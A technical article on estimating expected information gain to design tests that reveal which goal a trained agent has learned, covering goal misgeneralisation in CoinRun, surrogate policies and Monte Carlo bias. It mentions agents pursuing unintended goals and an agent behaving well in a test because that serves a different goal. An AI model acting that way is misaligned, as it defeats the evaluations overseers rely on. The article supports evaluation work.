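# Estimating expected information gain from finite rollouts of stochastic agent policies

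## Scoring a test by how well it separates possible goals

Expected information gain (EIG) is a score for comparing experiments before running them. It measures how much an experiment's result will reduce uncertainty about an unknown quantity, averaged over the possible results. When the unknown is a trained agent's goal, the experiment is a situation in which a tester places the agent to watch what it does. A good experiment is one in which agents with different goals would act differently. To compute the score, the tester simulates an agent with each possible goal and compares how they behave. Because the simulated agents act partly at random and each run takes computing time, the tester can only estimate the score from a limited number of runs, and the error can differ between experiments.

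### Why training leaves the goal open

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that it collects more of a numerical reward. The reward shapes what the agent does in the situations that come up during training. If two goals call for the same actions in all those situations, a perfect training record is consistent with both.

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level from left to right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.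 The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded. In the training levels, an agent trying to get the coin would behave the same way as one trying to get to the right-hand end, so a tester could not have worked out from the training record which goal the agent had learned.

The remaining ambiguity depends on the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of them helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates this result and also reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, calls a level non-distinguishing when every policy that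 is optimal for the stand-in goal (the right-hand end) is also optimal for the intended goal (the coin). It proves that, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the stand-in goal everywhere can still count as nearly optimal in training if the share of distinguishing levels does not exceed the shortfall from the optimum that training tolerates.

A tester who receives a finished agent cannot change its training but can choose new situations to test it in. Some of these will reveal much more about its goals than others.

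### Goals, surrogates and rollouts

Suppose the tester has the coin agent and does not know what it learned. A *goal hypothesis* is a candidate account of what the agent is trying to achieve. The tester writes down K of them (two in the running example, the coin and the right-hand end) and gives each a prior weight w, the probability, before any testing, that it is the right account. The weights sum to 1. A *test* is a situation or environment where the tester can place the agent, and the *outcome* is what the tester records from a run, either the full trajectory of states and actions or a summary such as where the run ended.

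After seeing an outcome, the tester updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The new weight of each goal hypothesis, its posterior, is proportional to its prior weight multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the hypothesis were true. That probability comes from a *surrogate policy*, a simulated agent that behaves as the tested agent would if the hypothesis were true. Langosco and colleagues write down the same posterior for their agents and mention that one natural way to build the surrogate is to train a fresh agent to maximise the candidate reward, then collect its runs. They say the resulting probabilities are intractable to compute in practice, but a tester can still draw runs from such a surrogate. One simulated run of a surrogate policy in a test is a *rollout*, and R is the number of rollouts per goal hypothesis and test.

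Outcomes vary from run to run even when the goal is fixed. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find one particular object in a maze, then tested them in mazes with two objects, often ones they had never encountered. Training had not constrained which of the two they chose. The researchers ran 100 episodes for each of 276 object pairs and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. An agent's preference, measured this way, is a set of outcome frequencies, and a single run is one sample from the distribution those frequencies estimate.

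One draw can also mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a scripted baseline that only moved or jumped to the right got the coin 55.5% of the time because the coin was often in its way. If a true coin-seeker never missed and both goals started with equal weight, seeing the agent pick up one coin would raise the weight on "get the coin" from 0.5 to only 0.64.

### Expected information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a list of goal hypotheses with weights w it is

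H(goal) = −Σₖ wₖ log₂ wₖ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural, and 1 nat is 1.443 bits. Two equally likely goals have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.469 bits, and the entropy is 0 when one goal has all the weight. For K goals, the entropy is largest, at log₂ K bits, when all the weights are equal.

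The EIG of a test is the expected fall in this uncertainty. Writing p(y) for the overall probability of outcome y, averaged over the goals by their prior weights,

EIG = H(goal) − Σᵧ p(y) H(goal | y)

where H(goal | y) is the entropy of the posterior after outcome y. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, trace the criterion to a 1956 paper by Lindley, and show that it equals the mutual information between the unknown and the outcome. Mutual information is symmetric, so the same number comes out if one measures uncertainty about the outcome instead:

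EIG = H(outcome) − Σₖ wₖ H(outcome | goal k)

A test's expected information gain is the unpredictability of its outcome when the goal is unknown, minus the average unpredictability that would remain if the goal were known. This difference is the part of the variation that the goal explains.

Two tests show how this works. All their numbers are invented, and both goal hypotheses start with a weight of 0.5.

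Test A moves the coin away from the right-hand end. An agent that seeks the coin ends at the coin with probability 0.8. An agent that seeks the right-hand end ends at the coin with probability 0.2, because it sometimes bumps into the coin on the way. If the two goals start with equal weight, the agent ends at the coin half the time. The weight on "get the coin" rises to 0.8 if it does and falls to 0.2 if it does not. Either way, the remaining entropy is 0.722 bits, so the test gains 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. The entropy of the outcome gives the same answer, since it is 1 bit when the goal is unknown and 0.722 bits when the goal is known.

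Test B is an open arena with no coin and no right-hand end. A run can finish in any of 50 cells, each with probability 1/50 under both goals. Every outcome leaves the weights at 0.5, so the test provides no information about the goal.

| | Outcome entropy | Average outcome entropy given the goal | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 1.000 bits | 0.722 bits | 0.278 bits |
| Test B | 5.644 bits | 5.644 bits | 0 bits |

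A tester who looked only for surprising behaviour would pick test B, where the outcome is far harder to predict. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) used the outcome form of EIG to choose questions to ask a person about the reward function they wanted. They pointed out the same problem, that the first term alone favours questions with noisy answers. Huan and colleagues note that ranking by outcome entropy, the first term, gives the right order if the noise is the same in every experiment, because the second term is then constant. The noise is rarely the same across agent environments, since a cramped corridor leaves much less room for random wandering than an open field does.

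EIG is never negative, and it is zero only when the outcome is independent of the goal, as in test B. It cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, because a test cannot remove more uncertainty than there is. With K goals, EIG is therefore at most log₂ K bits, or 1 bit in the running example. The outcome form also implies that a test with C possible outcomes has an EIG of at most log₂ C bits.

These statements are about averages, and a particular outcome can leave the tester less sure than before. Suppose the prior weight on "get the coin" is 0.9, and in test A the agent fails to end at the coin. The weight drops to 0.69 and the entropy nearly doubles, from 0.469 to 0.890 bits. The result is still informative, because the tester had been too confident. The EIG of test A is 0.105 bits under this prior and 0.278 bits with equal weights, so the score depends on the prior as well as the test and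 changes as evidence comes in.

*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) ranks environments by EIG in a setup much like tests A and B. Each environment is a tree-shaped puzzle in which a planner pays to uncover rewards before picking a path. The hypotheses concern how many steps ahead the planner looks (one, two or three) rather than its goal, and the simulated planners choose their actions partly at random. The score was about 0 in the smallest tree, where all three planners behaved alike, and 0.52 in the deepest, the highest of the five trees.

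Nevertheless, two of the three planners were hard to tell apart in the deepest tree because they behaved almost identically there. Exact inference recovered the planning depth every time in the second-deepest tree but only two times in three in the deepest. EIG adds up separation over all the hypotheses, so a test can score well by separating one of them cleanly from the rest. A tester who cares about one dangerous goal should compute the score for distinguishing that goal from the others.

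### What the score takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the true goal is on the list, but Langosco and colleagues' experiments show how easily it can be left out. "Get to the right-hand end" covers at least two goals, moving right and moving to the wall at the end of each level. Both send the agent to the same spot in an ordinary level, wherever the coin is, so test A would not distinguish them. The researchers built a level with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and each time passed through it and kept moving right, which favours "move right". A tester whose list had only the coin and the wall would have had no reason to build that level.

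Tests can rule out goals that predict different behaviour from what was observed, but Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that even a competent agent's observed choices only partly determine what it will do in a new environment, because different internal models of the world can produce the same choices so far. Observations from several environments narrow the range of possible behaviour, but they imply nothing about new situations without some assumption linking the agent's actual objective to the one the observer measures. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add that an agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks skill, and that an agent with a different goal may behave well in a test because doing so is useful to it.

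Both of those worries are about the surrogates. If the surrogate for "get the coin" jumps better than the tested agent, the tester will mistake the agent's clumsiness for evidence of another goal. EIG measures how well a test separates the surrogate policies, so it applies to the agent only to the extent that the surrogates resemble the agent.

### Estimating the score from rollouts

The probabilities in tests A and B were given. A tester with a real simulator often has only rollouts and must use Monte Carlo estimation, which replaces an average over all possible outcomes with an average over a random sample. To estimate the 0.8 in test A, the tester runs the coin-seeking surrogate R times and takes the fraction of runs that end at the coin. Such an estimate can be wrong because of variance or bias. Variance is the scatter between one estimate and the next. With 100 rollouts the fraction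 is typically off by about 0.04, and with 400 by about 0.02. Bias is the difference between the estimator's average value and the true value. The fraction has no bias, since its errors above and below 0.8 balance out. When an estimator is biased, averaging many repeated estimates removes the scatter but not the bias.

EIG estimates do have a bias, and it comes from a logarithm. A third way of writing the score makes the problem visible:

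EIG = the average, over goals and their outcomes, of log₂ [ p(y | goal) / p(y) ]

A sample estimates the outer average without bias, just as it does the fraction of runs ending at the coin. But p(y) is itself an average over all the goals, and it sits inside the logarithm. Suppose its true value is 0.5 and a small sample returns 0.25 half the time and 0.75 the other half. These estimates average to 0.5, but their base-2 logarithms, −2 and −0.415, average to −1.21, while log₂ 0.5 is −1. The logarithm curves downwards, so an underestimate of p(y) lowers it more than an equal overestimate raises it. Since p(y) is in the denominator, a logarithm that is too low makes the EIG too high, here by 0.21 bits. If the tester also has to estimate p(y | goal) from rollouts, a similar error in the numerator pushes the score down, and the two errors generally differ in size.

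More rollouts inside the logarithm shrink the error, at a rate that depends on the estimator and the test. The error is a particular concern for tests like Test B. With 50 cells and a handful of rollouts, the two surrogates will mostly finish in different cells by chance. The counts will then look as though the goals had produced different behaviour, so a worthless test can score higher than a useful one. This problem disappears when the tester can read off the exact probability that each surrogate policy gives to an outcome, because p(y) is then a weighted sum of K known numbers and nothing inside the logarithm needs estimating.

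## When the surrogate's action probabilities can be read

Many policies take the current state and return a probability for every available action. Neural networks that play games usually work this way, and the program draws each move at random from the probabilities in the network's last layer. If the tester has a short list of goal hypotheses and a surrogate policy of this kind for each, the tester can calculate how probable any recorded run was under every goal on the list, and the EIG estimate will have noise but no bias. This method cannot be used for goal spaces too large to list, or for policies that give samples without probabilities, such as agents that reason in text before acting.

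### Why the environment cancels

A run alternates between the environment and the agent. The environment supplies a starting state s₀, the agent takes action a₀, the environment moves to state s₁, and so on. The probability of the whole trajectory under goal k is therefore a product:

p(trajectory | goal k) = p(s₀) × πₖ(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × πₖ(a₁ | s₁) × …

Here πₖ(a | s) is the probability that the surrogate for goal k takes action a in state s. If the surrogate has a memory, this probability also depends on the history so far, and the rest is unchanged.

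The tester often has no way to read the environment's terms, for example when a physics engine produces them. But those terms are the same for every goal, because a moving platform responds to what the agent does, whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Write Fₖ for the product of the policy terms alone. In the ratio that EIG needs, the environment's terms appear in the numerator and in every part of the denominator, so they cancel:

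p(trajectory | goal k) / p(trajectory) = Fₖ / (w₁F₁ + … + w_K F_K)

For example, in a version of test A with two junctions, the coin-seeking surrogate turns towards the coin with probability 0.8 at each junction, and the surrogate that seeks the right-hand end does so with probability 0.2. For a run that turns towards the coin twice, F is 0.64 for the coin goal and 0.04 for the right-hand-end goal. With equal prior weights, the denominator is 0.34, so the ratio for the coin goal is 1.88 and its base-2 logarithm is 0.91. If a gate between the junctions opens at random, the probability that it opens does not affect this result.

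The denominator is an average of products, so the tester must multiply along the run first, then average over goals. Averaging the two policies at each junction and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the same run, instead of 0.34. That shortcut ignores what the tester learns about the goal from the first junction, and it raises the test's computed EIG from 0.46 to 0.56 bits.

The cancellation also requires the outcome to be the whole trajectory. If the tester records only where the run ended, the probability of that outcome is a sum over all the trajectories that end there, and the environment's terms do not cancel. The full trajectory also has an EIG at least as high as any summary of it, but it includes habits that have nothing to do with the surrogates' goals. Two separately trained surrogates will differ in these habits. Suppose one jumps on 55% of steps and the other on 45%.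 One step gives only 0.007 bits, but 100 steps give just under half a bit, which is more than test A gains from the coin. A summary chosen to reflect the goal would leave out most of this information.

### The estimator and its cost

The EIG is now an average of a quantity that the tester can calculate exactly for each rollout:

1. For each goal hypothesis, run its surrogate policy R times in the test and store the states and actions.
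2. For each stored trajectory, read from all K surrogates the probability of every action taken. Add the logarithms of these probabilities to get log F₁ to log F_K.
3. Combine the K values, using the prior weights, into the denominator above. Take the logarithm of the ratio for the goal whose surrogate produced the trajectory.
4. Average the R results for each goal, then take the weighted average over goals.

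The estimate is unbiased because of step 3. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2018) proves that passing an inner average through a strictly curved function, such as a logarithm, biases an estimate when that average varies from sample to sample. Here the average is an exact sum over the K listed goals, so it does not vary.

The noise can still be large. If test A is treated as a single choice between the coin and the right-hand end, a rollout in which the surrogate does what its goal suggests contributes 0.68 bits, and a rollout in which it does the opposite contributes −1.32. These give the correct average of 0.278 bits, but the standard deviation of one rollout is 0.8 bits. With 100 rollouts per goal, the estimate is typically off by about 0.06 bits, and reducing that error to 0.01 takes 3,200 per goal. Test B has no noise if the two surrogates wander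 in exactly the same way, because every ratio is then 1 and every logarithm is 0. Even a single rollout then gives the correct score.

The estimate requires K × R rollouts, with K probability evaluations for each. With K = 5 goals and R = 200 rollouts per goal, that makes 1,000 rollouts and 5,000 evaluations. A fifth of the evaluations need no extra computation, because each surrogate already calculates its own action probabilities to act, and the rest don't need the simulator.

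Training the surrogates can take far more computation than this. A surrogate trained on one set of levels may be unable to pursue its goal in a test with different physics, so the tester might have to train K new policies for every candidate test. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses among environments with different dynamics and estimates how informative each would be from policies that its reward-learning step has already produced. It contrasts this with an earlier method whose number of reinforcement-learning runs per round was proportional to the number of candidate environments times the number of rounds so far.

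### Summing over outcomes

When the tester can list the possible outcomes as well as the goals, and each surrogate reports the probability of every outcome, rollouts are unnecessary. With C outcomes,

EIG = Σₖ wₖ Σ_c p(y_c | goal k) log₂ [ p(y_c | goal k) / p(y_c) ]

This sum has K × C terms. For Test A, the four terms add up to 0.278 bits, with no sampling. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which trains language models to choose informative experiments, uses an average of this kind as a training reward. The paper notes that averaging removes the variance from drawing one particular goal and outcome, and that the result is exactly the EIG of the next experiment over the listed hypotheses, but not necessarily over every hypothesis of interest.

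Listing the outcomes helps even if the tester has to draw the goals at random. Rainforth and colleagues analysed an estimator that draws N goals from the prior, reads the C outcome probabilities for each, and averages them over the goals to estimate p(y_c). They proved that its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, the same rate as an ordinary average. Nested Monte Carlo samples N outcomes and estimates p(y) afresh for each one from M further goals, so it uses T = N × M samples. Its mean squared error is of order 1/N + 1/M², which falls in proportion to T^(−2/3) with the best split between N and M. To make the typical error ten times smaller, nested Monte Carlo needs 1,000 times as many samples, compared with 100 times as many for the estimator that lists the outcomes.

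Rainforth and colleagues observed both rates on a model from psychology experiments. The sum does better because the outcomes are fixed in advance, so the same N goals can be used to compute the average for every outcome. When the goals are a sample, the sum has a small downward bias that shrinks roughly as 1/N. With N = 1, for example, the goal average is that goal's own distribution, so the formula gives 0 for any test. The noise shrinks as 1/√N, so it soon becomes larger than the bias.

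A full trajectory has too many possible values to list. An agent with five actions can produce 95 trillion action sequences in 20 steps. At any one step, however, the sum covers only five actions.

### One action at a time

The chain rule for mutual information splits the information in a sequence into a sum of the information in the first item and what each later item adds once the earlier ones are known. *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) proves the corresponding result for a series of experiments in which each choice can depend on earlier outcomes. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) extends it to outcomes that depend on the history, as an agent's actions do, and *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (2022) derives the sum directly from the chain rule.

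In an agent's run, the environment's moves add nothing to the sum, because their probabilities do not depend on the goal once the state and action are known. The total is therefore the information in the actions:

EIG = Σₜ average over histories of [ H(Σₖ vₖ πₖ(· | sₜ)) − Σₖ vₖ H(πₖ(· | sₜ)) ]

The weights vₖ are the tester's weights after seeing the run up to step t. The bracket is the outcome form of EIG, applied to the next action. *CIG* (2026) applies the same chain rule to an agent that explores to learn the environment's dynamics, but there the information comes from the states.

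In the two-junction level, the first choice gives 0.278 bits. The weights on the two goals are then 0.8 and 0.2, in an order that depends on that choice. The second choice has an entropy of 0.904 bits when the goal is uncertain and 0.722 bits when it is known, so it adds 0.182 bits, for a total of 0.46. The second choice adds less than the first because it partly repeats what the tester already knows.

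At each step of a rollout, the tester reads all K action distributions, adds the bracketed difference in the formula to that rollout's total, and then uses the surrogate's action to update the weights. Averaging the totals as before gives an unbiased estimate of the EIG, and no total is negative. In the two-junction level, every rollout's total is exactly 0.46 bits, whereas the log ratio for a complete run has a standard deviation of 0.84 bits.

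*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) measures the benefit for a closely related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence from one language model to another is the average log ratio of the probabilities they give to text written by the first. EIG is a weighted average of such divergences, each taken from one surrogate to the mixture of all K. The paper compares GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, before and after fine-tuning to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts. The plain log ratio and the exact sum over each next token both averaged 6.76, but the standard deviation with one sample was 0.16 for the log ratio and 0.11 for the exact sum. At those values, the exact sum needs about half as many samples for the same precision. The running times were of the same order, since a language model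 calculates the probability of every next token anyway.

Amini and colleagues also state, as a theorem, that summing exact steps never increases the variance. This is true of each step alone but can fail for the total. Suppose one surrogate turns left or right at random and then jumps, while the other always turns right and then stops. With equal prior weights, every complete run identifies the goal, so every log ratio is exactly 1 bit. The step-by-step total averages 1 bit across runs, but it is 0.31 bits for a run that starts left and 1.23 for one that starts right. Plain log ratios can therefore be the better choice for tests that nearly always identify the goal. The tester can calculate both from the same rollouts and keep the one with lower variance.

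### Subtracting the policy's own randomness

Dropping the second term in the step-by-step formula is a mistake, because it sends the agent wherever its actions are hardest to predict. Test B showed the resulting error for a single outcome. The error grows over a trajectory, since an agent with nothing useful to do adds more entropy at every step.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) introduces an environment where this happens. A learner watches an expert in a small grid and tries to infer the expert's rewards. It chooses the expert's starting square and sees the resulting trajectory. A formula gives the probability of each action the expert might take, with better actions more likely. The learner knows the reward for reaching the goal square but not the penalties for three kinds of obstacle ("mud", "water"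 and "lava"). One corner is a "jail" that the expert can never leave. All five actions are equally good there, so the expert chooses among them with equal probability whatever the penalties are.

The researchers compared their methods with a score from 2023 that adds up the entropy of the expert's predicted actions along the trajectory. In the jail, this entropy is 2.32 bits per step, the maximum for five actions, whether or not the rewards are known. Maximizing this score therefore meant choosing the jail every time, and the learner found out nothing. Two scores based on EIG led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs, each with different random penalties.

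Bajgar and colleagues designed the jail as a counterexample, so it shows that the failure can be total but not how common it is. In their 8 × 8 grids with random rewards, the learner asked about one action at a time. With the entropy-only score, it stopped improving after about 50 queries and kept asking about states where several actions were about equally good. With the EIG scores, it continued to improve, although an older rule that queries states where the learner's policy risks a large loss did roughly as well.

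One of the two EIG scores, Reward-EIG, measures information about the rewards themselves, much as a tester would measure information about an agent's goal. The other, PAC-EIG (for "probably approximately correct"), measures information about whether the learner's current policy chooses a correct, nearly correct or wrong action in each state. A tester could similarly score a test only on how well it separates dangerous goals from harmless ones. To get a trajectory's probability for a group of possible rewards, Bajgar and colleagues average the action probabilities within the group at each step and then multiply the averages. Because the order of averaging and multiplying matters, this is exact for a single action but only an approximation for longer runs.

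In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) tested the subtraction with language models that play 20 Questions. The hidden person, animal or thing takes the place of the goal, and each question is a test. At each turn, the model proposes about 15 candidates that fit the answers so far, along with 15 possible questions. The program gives the candidates equal weight, reads the probability of each answer for each candidate from the model's output, and sums over the answers as in Rainforth and colleagues' estimator. It then asks the question with the highest EIG. The entropy-only version ignores how uncertain the answer would be if the candidate were known. A question about whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal therefore scores highly, because the two answers are about equally likely. But the answer is nearly as uncertain for any particular celebrity, so it does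 little to identify the person.

Each version played 100 games in each category. With GPT-4o, the success rates were:

| Category | Full EIG | Entropy only |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 93% | 88% |
| Celebrities | 86% | 64% |
| Things | 64% | 49% |

The standard errors are between 3 and 5 percentage points, so the gap for animals could be due to chance. But the full EIG gave a higher success rate in all 18 combinations of six models and three categories, by 5 to 25 points. GPT-4o and the other models in the study are now old, so these success rates don't show how well current models play. Comparing the two scores is still useful because each pair of results comes from the same model. The subtraction required no extra model calls because both terms use the same answer probabilities.

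It also matters which probabilities one reads, because the two forms of EIG are equal only if all the probabilities come from one consistent joint distribution. A language model's probabilities for the answer given the person are inconsistent with its probabilities for the person given the answer. In the study, using the probabilities for the person given the answer lowered GPT-4o's success rate on celebrities to 55%. In a timing comparison on the animal games with another model, that version took 41 hours instead of two and a half.

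*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) reports that BED-LLM does not always help. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did substantially worse on animals with BED-LLM than without it. One possible reason is that the model supplies both the list of candidates and the answer probabilities. If either is poor, the program can calculate the EIG accurately and still choose a bad question.

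## Nested Monte Carlo when there are many possible goals

Summing over the goals works only when the tester can go through the whole list for every rollout, and many goal spaces are too big for that. For example, a tester might describe a goal as a reward function with real-valued weights for how much the agent cares about the coin, speed and avoiding damage. With one weight, a grid of 100 values is fine enough to treat as a list, but six weights with 100 values each make a trillion combinations.

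When there are too many goals to sum over, the usual approach is to sample them from the prior. The p(y) inside the logarithm is then only an estimate, which brings back the upward bias that the exact sum avoided.

The tester still has to read action probabilities from the surrogates, and now needs a surrogate for any goal the prior might produce. This could be a planner that computes good actions for any given weights, or a single network that takes the weights as an input. Training a separate agent for every sampled goal would usually take far too much computation.

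### The estimator

Write θ for a goal, which may be one number or several. The nested Monte Carlo estimate is

EIG ≈ (1/N) Σₙ [ log p(yₙ | θₙ) − log ( (1/M) Σₘ p(yₙ | θₙₘ) ) ]

The tester calculates it as follows:

1. Draw a goal θₙ from the prior, run its surrogate once in the test and record the outcome yₙ.
2. Calculate the probability of yₙ under θₙ.
3. Draw M fresh goals from the prior and calculate the probability of the same outcome yₙ under each. The average of these M numbers is the estimate of p(yₙ).
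4. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the average.
5. Do this N times and average the results.

Huan and colleagues credit this estimator to a 2003 paper by Ryan. It needs N rollouts but N × (M + 1) probability calculations, because each run is generated once, by one goal's surrogate, and its probability is then calculated under that goal and M fresh ones. The environment's terms cancel, as they did for a short list of goals.

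Suppose the goal in the levels with junctions is now a single weight θ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the surrogate turns towards the coin with probability θ at every junction. In a level with one junction, the tester draws θ = 0.7 and the surrogate turns towards the coin. Four fresh goals of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 give an estimated p(y) of 0.55, their average, so this outcome contributes log₂(0.7/0.55) = 0.35 bits. With the true p(y) of 0.5, it would contribute 0.49 bits.

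### How large the bias is

The inner average equals p(y) × (1 + δ), where δ is the relative error. This error has mean zero and variance V/M, where V is the variance of p(y | θ)/p(y) over goals drawn from the prior. For small δ, ln(1 + δ) is about δ − δ²/2, which averages −V/(2M). The estimator subtracts this logarithm, so it is biased upward by about V/(2M) nats.

V has a useful interpretation. By Bayes' rule, p(y | θ)/p(y) is the posterior probability of θ divided by its prior probability. V therefore measures how unevenly the outcome reweights the goals, and statisticians call it the chi-squared distance between posterior and prior. Averaging over outcomes gives

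bias ≈ (1/2M) × average chi-squared distance (in nats)

Beck, Dia and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Bayesian experimental design*, derive the same constant and show that the remaining terms are of order 1/M².

A test that reveals nothing about the goal, such as Test B (the open arena), leaves the posterior equal to the prior, so V is zero and the estimator has no bias. The more a test reveals, the further the posterior moves from the prior and the more the estimator inflates the test's score. The table compares two levels in the example with a uniformly distributed θ.

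| | One junction | Ten junctions |
|---|---|---|
| True EIG | 0.279 bits | 1.232 bits |
| Average chi-squared distance | 0.33 | 1.97 |
| Approximate bias with M = 100 | 0.002 bits | 0.014 bits |

The longer level has 4.4 times the EIG and 5.9 times the bias. For more informative tests, the bias grows much faster than the EIG, because the average chi-squared distance is at least 2^EIG − 1, with EIG in bits. This bound holds because the information gained from any one outcome is at most the logarithm of 1 plus its chi-squared distance, again because the logarithm curves downwards. For a test with an EIG of 10 bits, the average distance is at least 1,023, and bringing the bias below 0.01 nats would take more than 50,000 inner goals for every outcome.

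Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*, measured this bias on a problem with 100 unknown parameters whose EIG they could calculate exactly. Averaged over 10,000 repetitions, the bias was always positive and grew more than proportionally with the true EIG. It also increased with EIG in most of their other settings. A bias that grows with EIG exaggerates the differences between tests but doesn't change their ranking.

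That pattern is common but not guaranteed, because the bias, unlike the EIG, depends on the chi-squared distance. Two tests with the same EIG can have different biases if one occasionally produces a very informative outcome and the other is moderately informative every time. Huan and colleagues show an example in which the bias moves the peak of the estimated EIG away from the best experiment.

### When no sampled goal matches

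The formula for the bias assumes that δ is small, and it fails badly if an outcome is impossible under most goals. Suppose there are K equally likely goals and the outcome always reveals which one the surrogate was pursuing. The outcome then has probability 1 under the surrogate's goal and 0 under any other. With probability (1 − 1/K)^M, none of the M inner goals is the surrogate's goal, so the inner average is zero and the estimate is infinite.

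With K = 10 and M = 5, this happens for 59% of outcomes. The true EIG is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The second-order formula predicts a bias of 1.3 bits, but the estimator's average is infinite for every M because a miss is always possible. Replacing the zero with a tiny number does not help much, because the choice of number then largely determines the score. With 10⁻¹², for instance, each miss contributes about 40 bits.

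A larger M makes a miss less likely. For 100 outcomes and K = 10, M must reach 88 to bring the chance of any miss down to 1%. With 10,000 goals, M must reach about 92,000, nine times the length of the list. An exact sum over the list would take less computation and have no bias. Nested sampling therefore makes sense for a long list only if many goals give each outcome a reasonable probability.

If a surrogate gives every action a positive probability, no run has a probability of exactly zero, but a long run's probability can be very close to zero. Beck and colleagues note that the probability of the data shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows, and that the computer may round all M probabilities to zero. For example, a 500-step run in which every action had a probability of 0.2 has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁵⁰, too small for a standard floating-point number. Working with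 logarithms, and subtracting the largest before converting back, keeps the M probabilities from all being rounded to zero. The sampling problem remains, because one or two of the M goals will typically fit the run far better than the rest, and their probabilities will make up nearly all of the average.

### Dividing the samples between the two loops

The estimate has noise as well as bias. Beck and colleagues show that its variance is C/N plus a smaller term of order 1/(N × M), where C is the variance of the exact log ratio across outcomes. The root-mean-square error is thus of order N^(−1/2) + 1/M. Sampling more outcomes reduces only the noise, so the tester needs more inner goals for each outcome to reduce the bias.

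Suppose the tester can make T = N × M probability calculations. If M is too small, the bias dominates, and if M is too large, there are too few outcomes and the noise dominates. The mean squared error is smallest when M is proportional to the square root of N, which makes the bias about 0.7 times the standard error. N then grows as T^(2/3) and M as T^(1/3), and the error falls as T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/2) for an ordinary average. Ten times the accuracy therefore requires 100 times as many outcomes and ten times as many goals for each outcome, which gives the factor of 1,000 mentioned earlier.

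The constant of proportionality depends on the test. With 10,000 outcomes, the best M is about 47 for the one-junction level and about 181 for the ten-junction level. A tester who uses the same M for both will have too few inner goals for the ten-junction level or waste calculations on the one-junction level.

Rainforth and colleagues checked these rates on a small problem with a known answer, the average logarithm of an integral over a normally distributed variable. They ran each version 1,000 times. With M proportional to the square root of N, the error fell at the predicted rate. With M equal to N, it fell more slowly, in proportion to T^(−1/4), also as predicted. When they held M fixed and increased only N, the estimates converged as fast as an ordinary average would, but to the wrong value, so their shrinking scatter would have made them look increasingly reliable.

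Rainforth and colleagues split a total of T samples into N = T^α outcomes with M = T^(1−α) inner samples each. In theory, the best α for very large budgets is 2/3. With a thousand samples, the best α was around 0.5, which gives about 32 outcomes with 32 inner samples each, rather than the 100 outcomes with ten each that the theoretical value would give. With ten million samples, the best α rose to about 0.6. Small budgets therefore called for more inner samples per outcome than the theory suggests, at least on this problem. In a harder problem with three nested averages, the best split for a million samples also changed when one of the inputs changed, so there seems to be no universal setting. A tester can instead check M by doubling it while keeping the same outcomes. If the estimate drops by more than the differences that matter between tests, M is too small.

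In their simulation of cancer-treatment decisions, the bias went up and down as M grew instead of shrinking steadily. This was apparently because each inner sample was either 0 or 1, so an average of M samples could take only M + 1 values. Surrogates that always choose the same action in the same state also produce only zeros and ones, so for them a single doubling of M may be misleading.

A third layer of averaging further increases the number of samples needed. This layer could arise if the surrogate is itself a planner that estimates each action's value by sampling possible futures, or if it has to predict another agent that does so. For three smooth layers, Rainforth and colleagues prove a best error rate of T^(−1/4), so reducing the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many samples.

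### Reusing the sampled goals

Counting probability calculations can understate the computation needed. If the surrogate is a planner, it may have to solve a new planning problem for each set of weights, and the plain estimator uses N × (M + 1) different sets. Dinkel and colleagues cut this number to N by reusing the outer goals as the inner sample. Each outcome's inner sample is the N − 1 goals that did not generate it. With N = 1,000, the tester would build 1,000 surrogates, compared with a million for the plain estimator with M = 999.

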